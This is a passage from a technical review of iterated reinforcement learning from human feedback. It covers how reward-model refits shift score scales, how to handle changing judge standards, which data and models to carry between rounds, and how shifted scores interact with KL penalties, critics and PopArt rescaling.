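Accuracy averaged 73% on batches included in training and 57% on later ones. In a second version of the task, annotators chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Accuracy in this version was 61% to 67% on included batches and 50% to 55% on later ones, hardly better than guessing. If some of the tested pairs were also in the training data, memorisation would account for part of the difference.

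Accuracy on a pair depends only on which answer scores higher, so changing the units of the scores can't affect it. The rise from 61.9% to 74.2% on the December batch therefore means that the last refit reversed the order of at least 12% of those pairs. That is a lot for one refit, and most of the reversals were in the direction the developers wanted.

The older batches are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues note that accuracy on them stayed level or rose slightly, and conclude that the newer reward models had not forgotten what they learned from earlier data. They credit this to their steady annotation guidelines. But level accuracy doesn't imply stable scores. The September and December models were right on 72.5% and 74.2% of the September batch. They could have ordered nearly all the pairs the same way, or made their mistakes on entirely different pairs, in which case they ordered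 53% of the batch differently. Comparing the two models' scores for each answer would show how much the scores changed.

### Scoring a frozen set with both models

A developer can do this by saving a set of outputs before the refit and scoring it with both reward models. Plotting the new scores against the old ones and fitting a straight line,

new score = a + k × old score + remainder

separates the two kinds of score drift. The constant a shows how far the zero point has moved, and k how much the spread has stretched. If the remainders are all close to zero and k is positive, the refit has only changed the units, and the line can convert old scores into new ones. Large remainders mean that something else has happened.

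Suppose the old scores of four answers to the same prompt are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and consider two possible refits.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Refit X | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.68 |
| Refit Y | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.68 |

Refit X lies exactly on the line −2 + 1.5 × old score. Refit Y contains the same four scores but swaps those of Answers 2 and 3. Its best-fitting line is −1.55 + 1.2 × old score, which misses each swapped answer by 1.35 points. X and Y have identical score distributions, so developers would not detect the swap by tracking the distribution during training, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sensibly advises. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would not reveal it either.

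Treating the slope as the change of units can also underestimate how much the scores stretched. Refit Y increased the standard deviation by a factor of 1.5, but its fitted slope is only 1.2, because re-ranking weakens the correlation between old and new scores, which lowers the slope. It helps to report the remainders and the share of pairs that changed order (one in six here) alongside the slope.

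The frozen set should contain several answers to each prompt, and each prompt needs its own constant a, because a refit can move each prompt's zero point separately. A single line through all the points could leave large remainders even if the refit kept each prompt's answers in the same order. Differences in score level between prompts can also reflect something other than quality. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. When they selected prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

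A developer also needs to know how large the remainders would be if nothing important had changed. Refitting the reward model on the old comparisons with a different random seed gives this baseline, and only remainders clearly above it point to the new data. Wang and colleagues used a similar control. They trained one reward model to reproduce the original model's predicted preferences and compared every other model with it. They also rescaled all the reward models with the same two constants, taken from the original model. Dividing each model's scores by that model's own standard deviation would have erased any stretch before they could measure it.

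The remainders can show what kind of answer gained or lost. Wang and colleagues saved 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from each of six policies and scored them with the old and new reward models. Then they calculated how the change in score varied with features such as headers, list markers and length among answers to the same prompt. Any constant that the refit added to all of a prompt's scores cancelled out. If answers with more headers gained more, training on the new scores should produce more headers. In the main experiment, this method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the six policies' forecasts agreed. A developer can therefore use a frozen set to learn something about a refit before any policy training begins.

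Frozen sets go out of date, however. If every saved answer comes from the first policy, the line describes only how the refit treated that policy's answers. Wang and colleagues recalculated their forecasts partway through training and found that the incentive after some changes to the reward model had grown or even switched sign, because the policy's answers had changed. A developer can add fresh answers each round, keep the old ones, and examine each round's answers separately.

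*HPSv3++* (2026) reports a frozen-set test in which even the reward model's weights stayed fixed. The model scores generated images and takes the stage of policy training as an extra input. Its developers scored the same images while varying only that input from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of scores within a group of images rose from 0.72 to 1.05 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.24 to 1.60 for SDXL, and from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image. This drift was deliberate, because the developers had designed the model to respond to the training stage. But the increases were 46%, 29% and 22%, so one conversion factor would not work for all three generators.

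When the refit reverses a pair, the test doesn't show which order is right. The new order may correct an old mistake or introduce a new one, and the only way to find out is to ask judges about a sample of the reversed pairs. The survey's advice to document normalisation rules and store each version with its reward model is also useful here, because without the old constants a developer can't reconstruct the scores that the earlier policy was trained on.

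### When judges' standards change

Judges' standards can also change between rounds. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project. When they retested some of their simpler models, the differences between those models were smaller than in an earlier test. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but thought the workers' expectations might also have changed, since the workers had mostly been talking to better models.

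If most of the comparisons predate a change in judges' preferences, the refitted reward model can keep the old preference. Suppose judges used to prefer replies with emoji 73% of the time and now prefer them only 27% of the time, so the correct reward gap between replies with and without emoji has gone from +1 to −1. If 80% of the comparisons date from before the change, the pooled preference is 64% and the fitted gap is +0.57. Training on this reward would still push the policy to use emoji, which current judges dislike. More data in the same proportions would not help.

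One solution is to give comparisons less weight as they age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this with non-stationary DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the paper's experiments on datasets collected in advance, standard methods treated the changed preferences as labelling errors and learned the old ones, which made up most of the data. Non-stationary DPO still performed well when preferences changed strongly, and matched the standard methods when they barely changed.

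The same weights can go into a reward model's loss. In the emoji example, counting each old comparison as a tenth of a new one changes the fitted gap from +0.57 to −0.40. The sign is now right, but the gap is still less than half the size it should be. Weighting also shrinks the effective dataset. With 80,000 old comparisons and 20,000 new ones, the total weight falls from 100,000 to 28,000. It also discounts what the old comparisons showed about accuracy and clarity, even though the judges may not have changed their minds about those. How heavily to discount depends on how fast standards are changing, and experiments on which old data to keep are also relevant to that choice.

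Holding old scores fixed would be a mistake in this situation. If a developer required every refit to reproduce the old scores on a frozen set, the reply with emoji would keep its one-point advantage, which conflicts with the new comparisons. Fixing the score of just one output is less restrictive but can still mislead. Suppose the developer holds an output full of emoji at zero. When judges turn against emoji, that output falls by 2 points relative to plain replies, and since its own score can't move, the score of every plain reply rises by 2. A policy that writes plain replies would seem to have improved by 2 points even though its replies stayed the same.

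A reward model could also take the date of a comparison as an input, much as *HPSv3++* takes the stage of training. It could then learn the old and current standards from the full dataset and score new outputs by the current one. A developer who needs scores that are comparable over time could apply the old standard to both old and new outputs. This only works if each period has enough comparisons for the model to learn what changed.

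All these remedies require the developer to know that the standards have changed, which can't be determined from the scores alone. The developer can check directly by giving current judges some of the old pairs without telling them the earlier verdicts. If they disagree with the old choices more often than the earlier judges would have disagreed with one another, the standards have probably changed. Judges often disagree even when standards are stable, so the check needs several judges per pair. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and compared an untrained reward model with trained ones. Training barely changed the accuracy of their main type of reward model when it was measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about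 71%. Relying on single labels made a real improvement in the reward model hard to detect, and it could make a change in the judges' standards just as hard to detect.

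## Which data, reward models and policies to carry into the next round

At the end of a round, a developer has comparisons, a reward model and a trained policy, and must decide which to reuse. The choice affects how good the next policy becomes and whether scores from different rounds share a scale. Much of the evidence comes from simulations in which a large reward model, called the gold reward model, stands in for the human judges. The gold model never changes, so researchers can use its scores to compare policies from different rounds, but real projects have no such model.

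### The predicted gain from splitting training into rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used such a simulation to measure overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while quality by the true standard stalls or falls. A gold model with 6 billion parameters picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these choices and trained policies against them. The resulting gain in gold score followed the formula

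R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the runs (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The gold score rises, peaks and then falls.

Now suppose the developer covers the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k gains gives

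R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so splitting the training adds βd log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gains 3.1 points, two gain 5.2, four gain 7.3 and eight gain 9.3. The α term stays the same however many rounds there are. Gao and colleagues associate it with random errors in the reward model, which iteration would not reduce.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it with a multi-round experiment, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds because their curve is unreliable at very short distances. It has to fail eventually, since log k grows without limit. The formula is also optimistic about later rounds. If the developer can choose the distance as well, the best total gain is k times the best gain from a single round, so the fourth round would have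 to be as productive as the first. In the example, four rounds would raise the peak from 3.1 points at a distance of 10 to 12.4 points at a distance of 41.

### A four-round simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a multi-round experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model supplied the preferences. They then trained a new reward model, starting from the same base model with a random output layer, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Each configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration with four. At their KL coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with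 natural logarithms) lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

With all the comparisons kept and the policy restarted each round, the reward models moved closer to the gold model and overoptimisation shrank. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Because a restarted policy covers the whole distance again each round, these results don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula, but they are evidence against the idea that every round is equally productive.

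Wolf and colleagues wanted a measure of how far each reward model was from the gold model that would also capture disagreement among the highest-scoring answers, which averages can hide. They first shifted and stretched each model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so two models that differed only by a change of units would count as identical. Then they compared the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

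MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from one model, b and b′ are scores from the other, and k measures the similarity of two scores, equalling 1 when they are the same and falling towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the total is zero. In every round, the discrepancy fell while the policy's answers were approaching those in the comparisons, then rose as the policy moved further away. It rose fastest in the first round.

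The measure compares distributions, so it does not account for which answer received which score. A low discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless the trained policies' gold scores also improve, as they did here.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues discuss whether the reward model would eventually stop changing, using a theory of models that influence their own future data. A reward model is "performatively stable" if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons of that policy's answers and refitting would give back the same reward model. The theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks the first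 condition. The free zero point breaks the second, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

### Keeping all, some or only the latest comparisons

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of assembling the training data: keeping every comparison (4,000 by the fourth round), sampling equally from each round for a total of 1,000, and using only the latest 1,000. In each case, they restarted the policy every round and used only the newest reward model. Keeping every comparison gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Sampling came second, slightly ahead of using only the latest data. All three did far better than a single round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats.

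The last two methods used datasets of the same size, and replacing three-quarters of the new comparisons with old ones helped only a little, so most of the benefit of keeping everything probably came from having more data. Gao and colleagues' results support this. In their simulation, four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. If a similar threshold applied to Wolf and colleagues' models, only the developer who kept everything would have reached it.

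Keeping all the old data also appears to work in a production system. Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on all the comparisons they had collected by the end of December 2024. Accuracy rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December model on replies to existing conversations, and from 57.3% to 65.0% on live chats. Some of this rise is automatic, because the December model had trained on batches that the September model had not. Nie and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on only the latest batch, so the result shows no obvious harm from old data but does not show how much it helped.

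Pooling comparisons does not by itself put the rounds on a common scale. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, both answers in a pair always came from the same policy, so only the reward model's shared parameters connected answers from different rounds. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) connected them directly by comparing the updated policy's answers with the previous policy's. Over two rounds, mixing these comparisons with the first round's preference data produced a better policy than either kind of data alone. The reward model got slightly worse when it was trained only on comparisons between the two policies.

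Old comparisons cannot replace new ones once the policy has moved far enough. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites results from Bai and colleagues in which the trained policy's answers were, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting one.

But human comparisons are expensive, so some methods try to avoid collecting new ones. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MetaRM, which uses unlabelled answers from the latest policy. For each update, the algorithm samples several answers per prompt and makes a trial change to the reward model that spreads their scores further apart. It then calculates the usual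 loss on a batch of old comparisons using the trial parameters, and applies the resulting correction to the original parameters. According to the paper's analysis, this gives more weight to old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers.

The base model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the policy's win rates against the starting policy on helpfulness were 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% in rounds one to four. On summaries, they were 51%, 55%, 67%, 78% and 72% over five rounds. Each percentage comes from only 100 prompts, so a drop of 5 or 6 points could be sampling error, but the final round was also worse on the third task and in the human evaluations.

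Dou and colleagues motivate MetaRM by showing that score gaps between answers narrow during policy training, which they read as the reward model losing its ability to tell answers apart. But their diversity measures show that ordinary policy training also made answers much more alike, and even a perfect reward model would give similar answers similar scores. The quantity MetaRM increases also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score raises it without adding information about which answer is better. The old comparisons limit this, but no judge has checked whether the wider gaps between new answers favor the better ones.

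### Averages and minima of scores from different rounds

A developer could also keep the old reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied ensembles, or groups of reward models, in a single round. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from different rounds, each trained on a different policy's answers. They tried two ways of combining the scores: averaging them, and taking the lowest, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. They also averaged the models' parameters to produce a single reward model, which takes less compute to run.

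With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone, but worse than pooling all the comparisons. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging and taking the minimum both improved substantially and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

The two methods depend on units in different ways. Suppose an older and a newer reward model disagree about which of answers A and B is better, and both place C between them.

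| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Newer model | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Average, newer model raised by 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| Minimum, newer model raised by 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Minimum, newer model lowered by 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | B |
| Average, newer model doubled | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |

In the original units, the minimum works as intended and favours C, which neither model scores badly. Raising all the newer model's scores by 3 changes none of its predicted preferences, but the older model then supplies every minimum and the newer one has no influence. Lowering them by 3 does the reverse. These shifts don't affect the ranking by average, because they add the same amount to every answer's average. But the average is sensitive to the spread of each model's scores. When the newer model's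 scores double, they outweigh the older model's and B wins. A reward model that trained for longer, or on more consistent labels, could therefore gain influence without being any better at ranking.

Wolf and colleagues' formulas for the average and the minimum use raw scores. Their appendices describe standardising scores for the distribution comparison, but no step that aligns the reward models before combining them. Because each model began with a random output layer, the zero points probably differed, and one model may have supplied the minimum for most answers. The good results with the larger reward models show that unaligned scores can still work, but not how well the minimum works when every model supplies it for some answers. Aligning the scores could therefore change how the methods compare.

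In experiments on simulated control tasks, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, normalised each ensemble member separately before averaging. For language models, taking the minimum score across the ensemble can still be a problem after this correction. Each prompt has its own zero point, so with a single correction per model, the older model might give the lowest score on tax questions and the newer one on poems.

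Averaging parameters avoids choosing between scores but creates a new scale. A score is the product of the output layer's weights and the internal representation, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. If two models have weights of 1 and 3 and representations of 2 and 4, their scores are 2 and 12, which average 7. The merged model has a weight of 2 and a representation of 3, so its score is 6.

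### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Wolf and colleagues also varied where the policy began each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the last trained policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimised rarely recovered. After the continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, which made the policy's answers too uniform for further training to find better ones. The sampled data did not cause the failure, since policies that restarted and used the same data improved every round.

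A compromise was to start from parameters partway between those at the start and end of the previous round. Results then improved steadily on average, especially with larger reward models, but this did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting also discards useful training and limits how far the policy can move. Gao and colleagues' formula, which adds up the distances covered in successive rounds, applies to a policy that continues from the previous round, which the simulation suggests is also the riskier way to iterate.

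Ziegler and colleagues continued the policy and their summarisation runs didn't collapse, but their conditions were very different. They refitted the reward model 19 times in one run, so the policy never trained for long against the same errors. Because they collected labels fastest at the beginning and spaced the refits evenly by number of labels, about half of the refits fell in the first 30% of policy training. They always measured the KL penalty from the original language model, and its coefficient, applied to normalised scores, was at least 300 times the one in the simulation. When Wolf and colleagues started policies partway, they measured the much weaker penalty from each round's starting point, so the total distance from the original model could build up.

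Ziegler and colleagues also compared some old outputs with new ones. To track progress, they regularly showed judges two answers from the original model alongside two from the current policy, and added the results to the reward model's training data. Each refit therefore included direct evidence of how much better the new answers were than the originals.

To test whether the extra labels from newer policies were worthwhile, they compared this online method with an offline one that took all 60,000 labels from the original model's outputs. Judges preferred the online policy's summaries for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts.

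Each summarisation comparison used 1,024 articles, but the results are still uncertain because the team could not afford to repeat training runs with human judges. The online Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. If chance differences between runs can outweigh a doubling of the data, they could also account for a good part of a 64% win rate. Ziegler and colleagues warn similarly about the online policy's lead on an automatic measure of summary quality. The judges' preferences were also questionable. The online policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which judges liked, perhaps because copied text is quick to check. The researchers had not wanted the copying and said that online collection made it harder to notice.

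### Training a fresh policy on an old reward model

A policy that restarts needs a reward model that can sensibly score both its poor early answers and its good later ones. A reward model refitted alongside a continuing policy may never have learned to score poor answers, because that policy stopped producing them long ago.

McKinney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using 2,000 comparisons labelled according to the true reward. Then they froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. They varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training gave better original policies but worse new ones. For each setting, they ran the procedure ten times and trained five new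 policies per run.

In the 8-million-step runs, most comparisons involved clips with high true reward, and few covered the transition from bad to good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to the good clips and could not guide a new policy that had not yet learned to run. An unsuitable reward scale probably wasn't the cause, because they normalised the rewards again when training the new policies. In a small grid world, longer training had no such effect. In a larger one with two rooms, new policies trained on a single reward model often failed because it gave spuriously high rewards in places the original policy seldom visited. Averaging five separately normalised reward models prevented these failures.

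*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports a more encouraging result from using comparisons to learn a correction that is added to a reward function written by a person. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, new policies trained on the corrected reward performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true one. Much longer training improved the pandemic policy further but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The authors therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. The evidence comes from three random seeds.

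Two features of the method could explain the difference from HalfCheetah, although the experiments don't isolate them. The written reward function covers every situation, including those an early policy encounters, and the training loss discourages corrections where that function already agrees with the judge. Every comparison is also between the current policy and the same reference policy, so the data always includes behaviour from a policy other than the latest one. Language model developers rarely have a reward function to start from, but they could keep comparing new answers with those of a fixed earlier model.

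### From small simulations to large models

Small simulations can be repeated. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each four-round run, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. They could therefore run most configurations eight times, while Ziegler and colleagues had to draw conclusions from individual runs. Because results vary so much between runs, repetition is a serious advantage for showing that a mechanism exists, such as a policy failing to recover from overoptimisation.

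Rankings of methods are less likely to carry over to larger models. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the average and the minimum did clearly worse than pooling the data at 70 million parameters, but nearly as well at 160 million. Reward models for commercial chatbots can be hundreds of times larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimised less, whereas policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance. So reward model size probably matters more than policy size when judging whether a simulated result will apply.

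Using a gold reward model as the judge also simplifies the problem. It gives every answer a score, so there is a true scale for the smaller models to recover, whereas human votes may not fit any single set of scores. Its scoring also never changes, so old comparisons stay correct, which favours keeping them all. Real judges' standards can shift between rounds, and neither simulation includes such shifts.

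## How shifted scores affect policy training

Policy training maximises the score minus a KL penalty. Under this objective, a refit that only moves the zero point of the scores leaves the ideal policy unchanged. A refit that widens the spread of scores moves the ideal policy further from the reference policy, and one that re-ranks outputs makes it favour different outputs. Real training approaches the ideal policy in small steps, using a critic and sometimes stored old rewards, so a change of units that leaves the ideal policy unchanged can still harm training.

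### The policy that maximises score minus penalty

For a single prompt x, training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π is the policy, ρ the reference policy and β the penalty coefficient. Since r equals β · log e^(r/β), the two terms combine into

−β · log(π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))

The quantity ρ · e^(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its total over all answers, Z(x), need not be 1. Dividing by Z(x) makes it one, and only adds β log Z(x) to the objective, which the policy can't influence. The rest of the objective is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

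π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, the best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by e^(score/β) and rescales them to total 1.

Adding a constant to every score multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the best policy stays the same. The constant can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z(x). The constants that comparisons within a prompt can't determine are therefore exactly the ones that don't affect the best policy. Multiplying every score by c does change the best policy, just as dividing β by c would. If a refit multiplies the scores by 1.5, a β of 0.03 acts like a β of 0.02.

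Outputs A, B and C illustrate each case. Their scores were −1, 0 and 1 but shifted when output D joined the set. The table shows how the best policy would divide probability among these three if β is 1 and the reference policy assigns them equal probability.

| Scores of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: −1, 0, 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| All lowered by 0.75: −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
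| Standardised before D: −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Standardised after D: −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 | 15% | 29% | 57% |
| B and C re-ranked: −1, 1, 0 | 9% | 67% | 24% |

The gap between C and A narrows from the first standardised row to the second, which reduces C's share against A alone from 92% to 79%, although no judge's preferences have changed.

A β of 1 is far higher than usual. At 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the best policy would give C almost all the probability in both standardised rows. But long answers are rarely equally likely under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is a million times less likely to produce C than A. The best policy still produces C rather than A more than 99.99% of the time with the wider gap, but only 42% of the time with the narrower one. At a low β, a change in spread mainly affects good answers that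 the reference policy rarely produces.

The change also affects how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If the scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is s² / (2β²). Doubling the spread therefore quadruples the divergence. It also doubles the distance in Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation, which is the square root of the divergence. With the constants invented for that formula earlier, the gain in true quality is 3.1 points at a distance of 10 and 2.0 points at a distance of 20. A refit that doubled every score would leave the order of every pair unchanged but could remove about a third of the gain.

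These calculations describe where training would end if it ran long enough. In an experiment with a known reward for cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of the best possible one. A significant gap remained after 2 million sampled continuations, their usual amount, and further training mostly closed it. After a short round of training, a stretched scale would have changed the policy less than the formula predicts.

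### Adjusting β to hold the distance steady

One way to limit the damage from a stretched scale is to fix how far the policy may move and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their style tasks, with a target KL divergence of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text. The controller calculates the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the divergence is 12 nats and the target is 10, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A stronger penalty then pulls the policy back.

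They introduced the controller because training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. It also corrects for a uniform stretch of the scores. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to β, so if a refit doubles the scores, the controller returns the policy to its target divergence by doubling β, which restores the ratio. At the maximum rate of 2% per adjustment, this takes 35 adjustments, during which the penalty is too weak.

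The controller can't correct for a refit that changes how responses are ranked, because the policy can stay at the target divergence while favoring different responses. It also controls only the average divergence across prompts. If a refit stretches the scores for tax questions but not for poems, the policy can move too far on tax questions and not far enough on poems while the average stays on target. In iterated training, a better reward model may justify moving further from the original model, but a controller with a fixed target would prevent this.

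Ziegler and colleagues kept β constant in their summarisation runs, where refitting the reward model helped most, and relied instead on rescaling the scores after each refit.

### Fixed penalties for malformed text

Ziegler and colleagues also gave some outputs a fixed score of −1 in place of the reward model's score. These were summaries without a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens (the word fragments that language models write) and story continuations without a full stop in a set range. This penalty made it easy to cut every output at a natural end before showing it to judges.

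The original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a fixed score of −1 put malformed text one standard deviation below the original average. On a scale that can drift, the same −1 could be a severe punishment or a reward. If a refit lowered typical scores to −3 and nobody rescaled them, a policy could gain 2 points by leaving out the line break, because the malformed text would still score −1. The shift doesn't cancel because it applies only to outputs that the reward model scores.

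In the running example, malformed text scores −1, the same as A and one point below B. If the scores of A, B and C all drop by 0.75 while malformed text stays at −1, it scores higher than A and only 0.25 below B. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, malformed text's share of its combined probability with B rises from 27% to 44%.

Even on a perfectly stable scale, the policy could sometimes score higher by breaking the format. If the original model's scores were normally distributed, about 16% of its well-formed outputs would score below −1, the score for a broken format. Subtracting a fixed amount from the output's score instead would remove this incentive and make the zero point irrelevant again, though the penalty's strength would still depend on the spread of scores. The same is true of any term that developers add to a learned score, such as a penalty for length or a bonus for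 a correct answer.

### A critic trained on the old scores

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a score before using it. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the expected reward, and subtract its prediction from the actual reward to get the advantage. The algorithm then makes an output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

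Suppose the policy produces A, B and C equally often and the critic correctly predicts their average score of 0. Their advantages are −1, 0 and 1. A refit then lowers all three scores by 0.75 while the critic still predicts 0, so the advantages become −1.75, −0.75 and 0.25. Training then makes B less likely, although its score is still average, and reinforces C only a quarter as strongly as before.

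The extra −0.75 has no effect when averaged over every answer the policy could have written, because the probabilities must total 1 and its effects on different answers cancel. But a batch contains only a tiny sample of those answers. Pushing down the probability of every sampled answer shifts probability to answers the policy did not produce, which may be worse. The error therefore acts as noise. In the example, it raises the mean squared advantage from 0.67 to 1.23, and the increase carries no information about which output is better.

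How long this lasts depends on how fast the critic learns. If each update removed 5% of the remaining error, the critic would need about 40 updates to reduce an error of 0.75 to below 0.1. After a batch refit, the developer can pause the policy and train the critic alone until it has caught up. Continuous refits leave no natural point to pause, although each shift is probably smaller.

Subtracting the average reward of the current batch immediately removes a uniform shift. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe a policy-gradient update that uses rewards normalised over a batch. They explain that this reduces noise in the updates, which would otherwise slow training and could lead to worse solutions. However, a batch average doesn't remove constants that differ between prompts. For example, the two haiku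 with scores of 4 and 3 and the two tax answers with scores of 1 and 0 have an average of 2, so the worse haiku gets an advantage of +1 and the better tax answer gets −1. With enough samples per prompt these errors also cancel, but until then they add noise.

Stretching the scores also makes the critic's errors and updates larger. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, helps by dividing each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. In experiments on Atari games, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam seemed to neutralise many of the differences in reward scale for an agent with a single value output. This evidence concerns the size of the training steps, but Adam can't restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because it acts on their combined gradient.

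### Rescaling the critic's targets

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed a method called Pop-Art (later usually PopArt) for critics whose targets change in size. They wanted one program to learn many Atari games. In Pong each point is worth 1, whereas eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600. An earlier program had cut every reward to between −1 and 1, which made learning easier but changed the goal, since it rewarded how often the player scored and ignored how much.

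PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets. The network learns the standardised targets, and its prediction in the original units is

σ · (w · h + b) + μ

where h is the network's internal representation and w and b belong to its last layer. Changing μ and σ would normally alter every prediction, so PopArt changes the last layer at the same moment:

new w = (old σ / new σ) · old w
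new b = (old σ · old b + old μ − new μ) / new σ

All predictions in the original units then stay unchanged. For instance, if σ doubles from 1 to 2 and μ stays at 0, w and b are both halved, and multiplying the output by the new σ restores the old values.

Standardising the targets keeps later training steps at a suitable size. van Hasselt and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. Their method also limits the effect of an unusually large target. With a step size of 0.0001 for the running statistics, the standardised target always lies between −100 and 100. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used a step size of 0.0003, which needed no tuning, in an agent that trained a policy and a critic together.

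PopArt was designed for rewards that keep their meaning while the policy earns more or less of them. When a refit shifts all scores by −0.75, PopArt preserves the critic's predictions even though they no longer match the scores. The critic then has to learn the new level, although PopArt keeps the learning steps a reasonable size.

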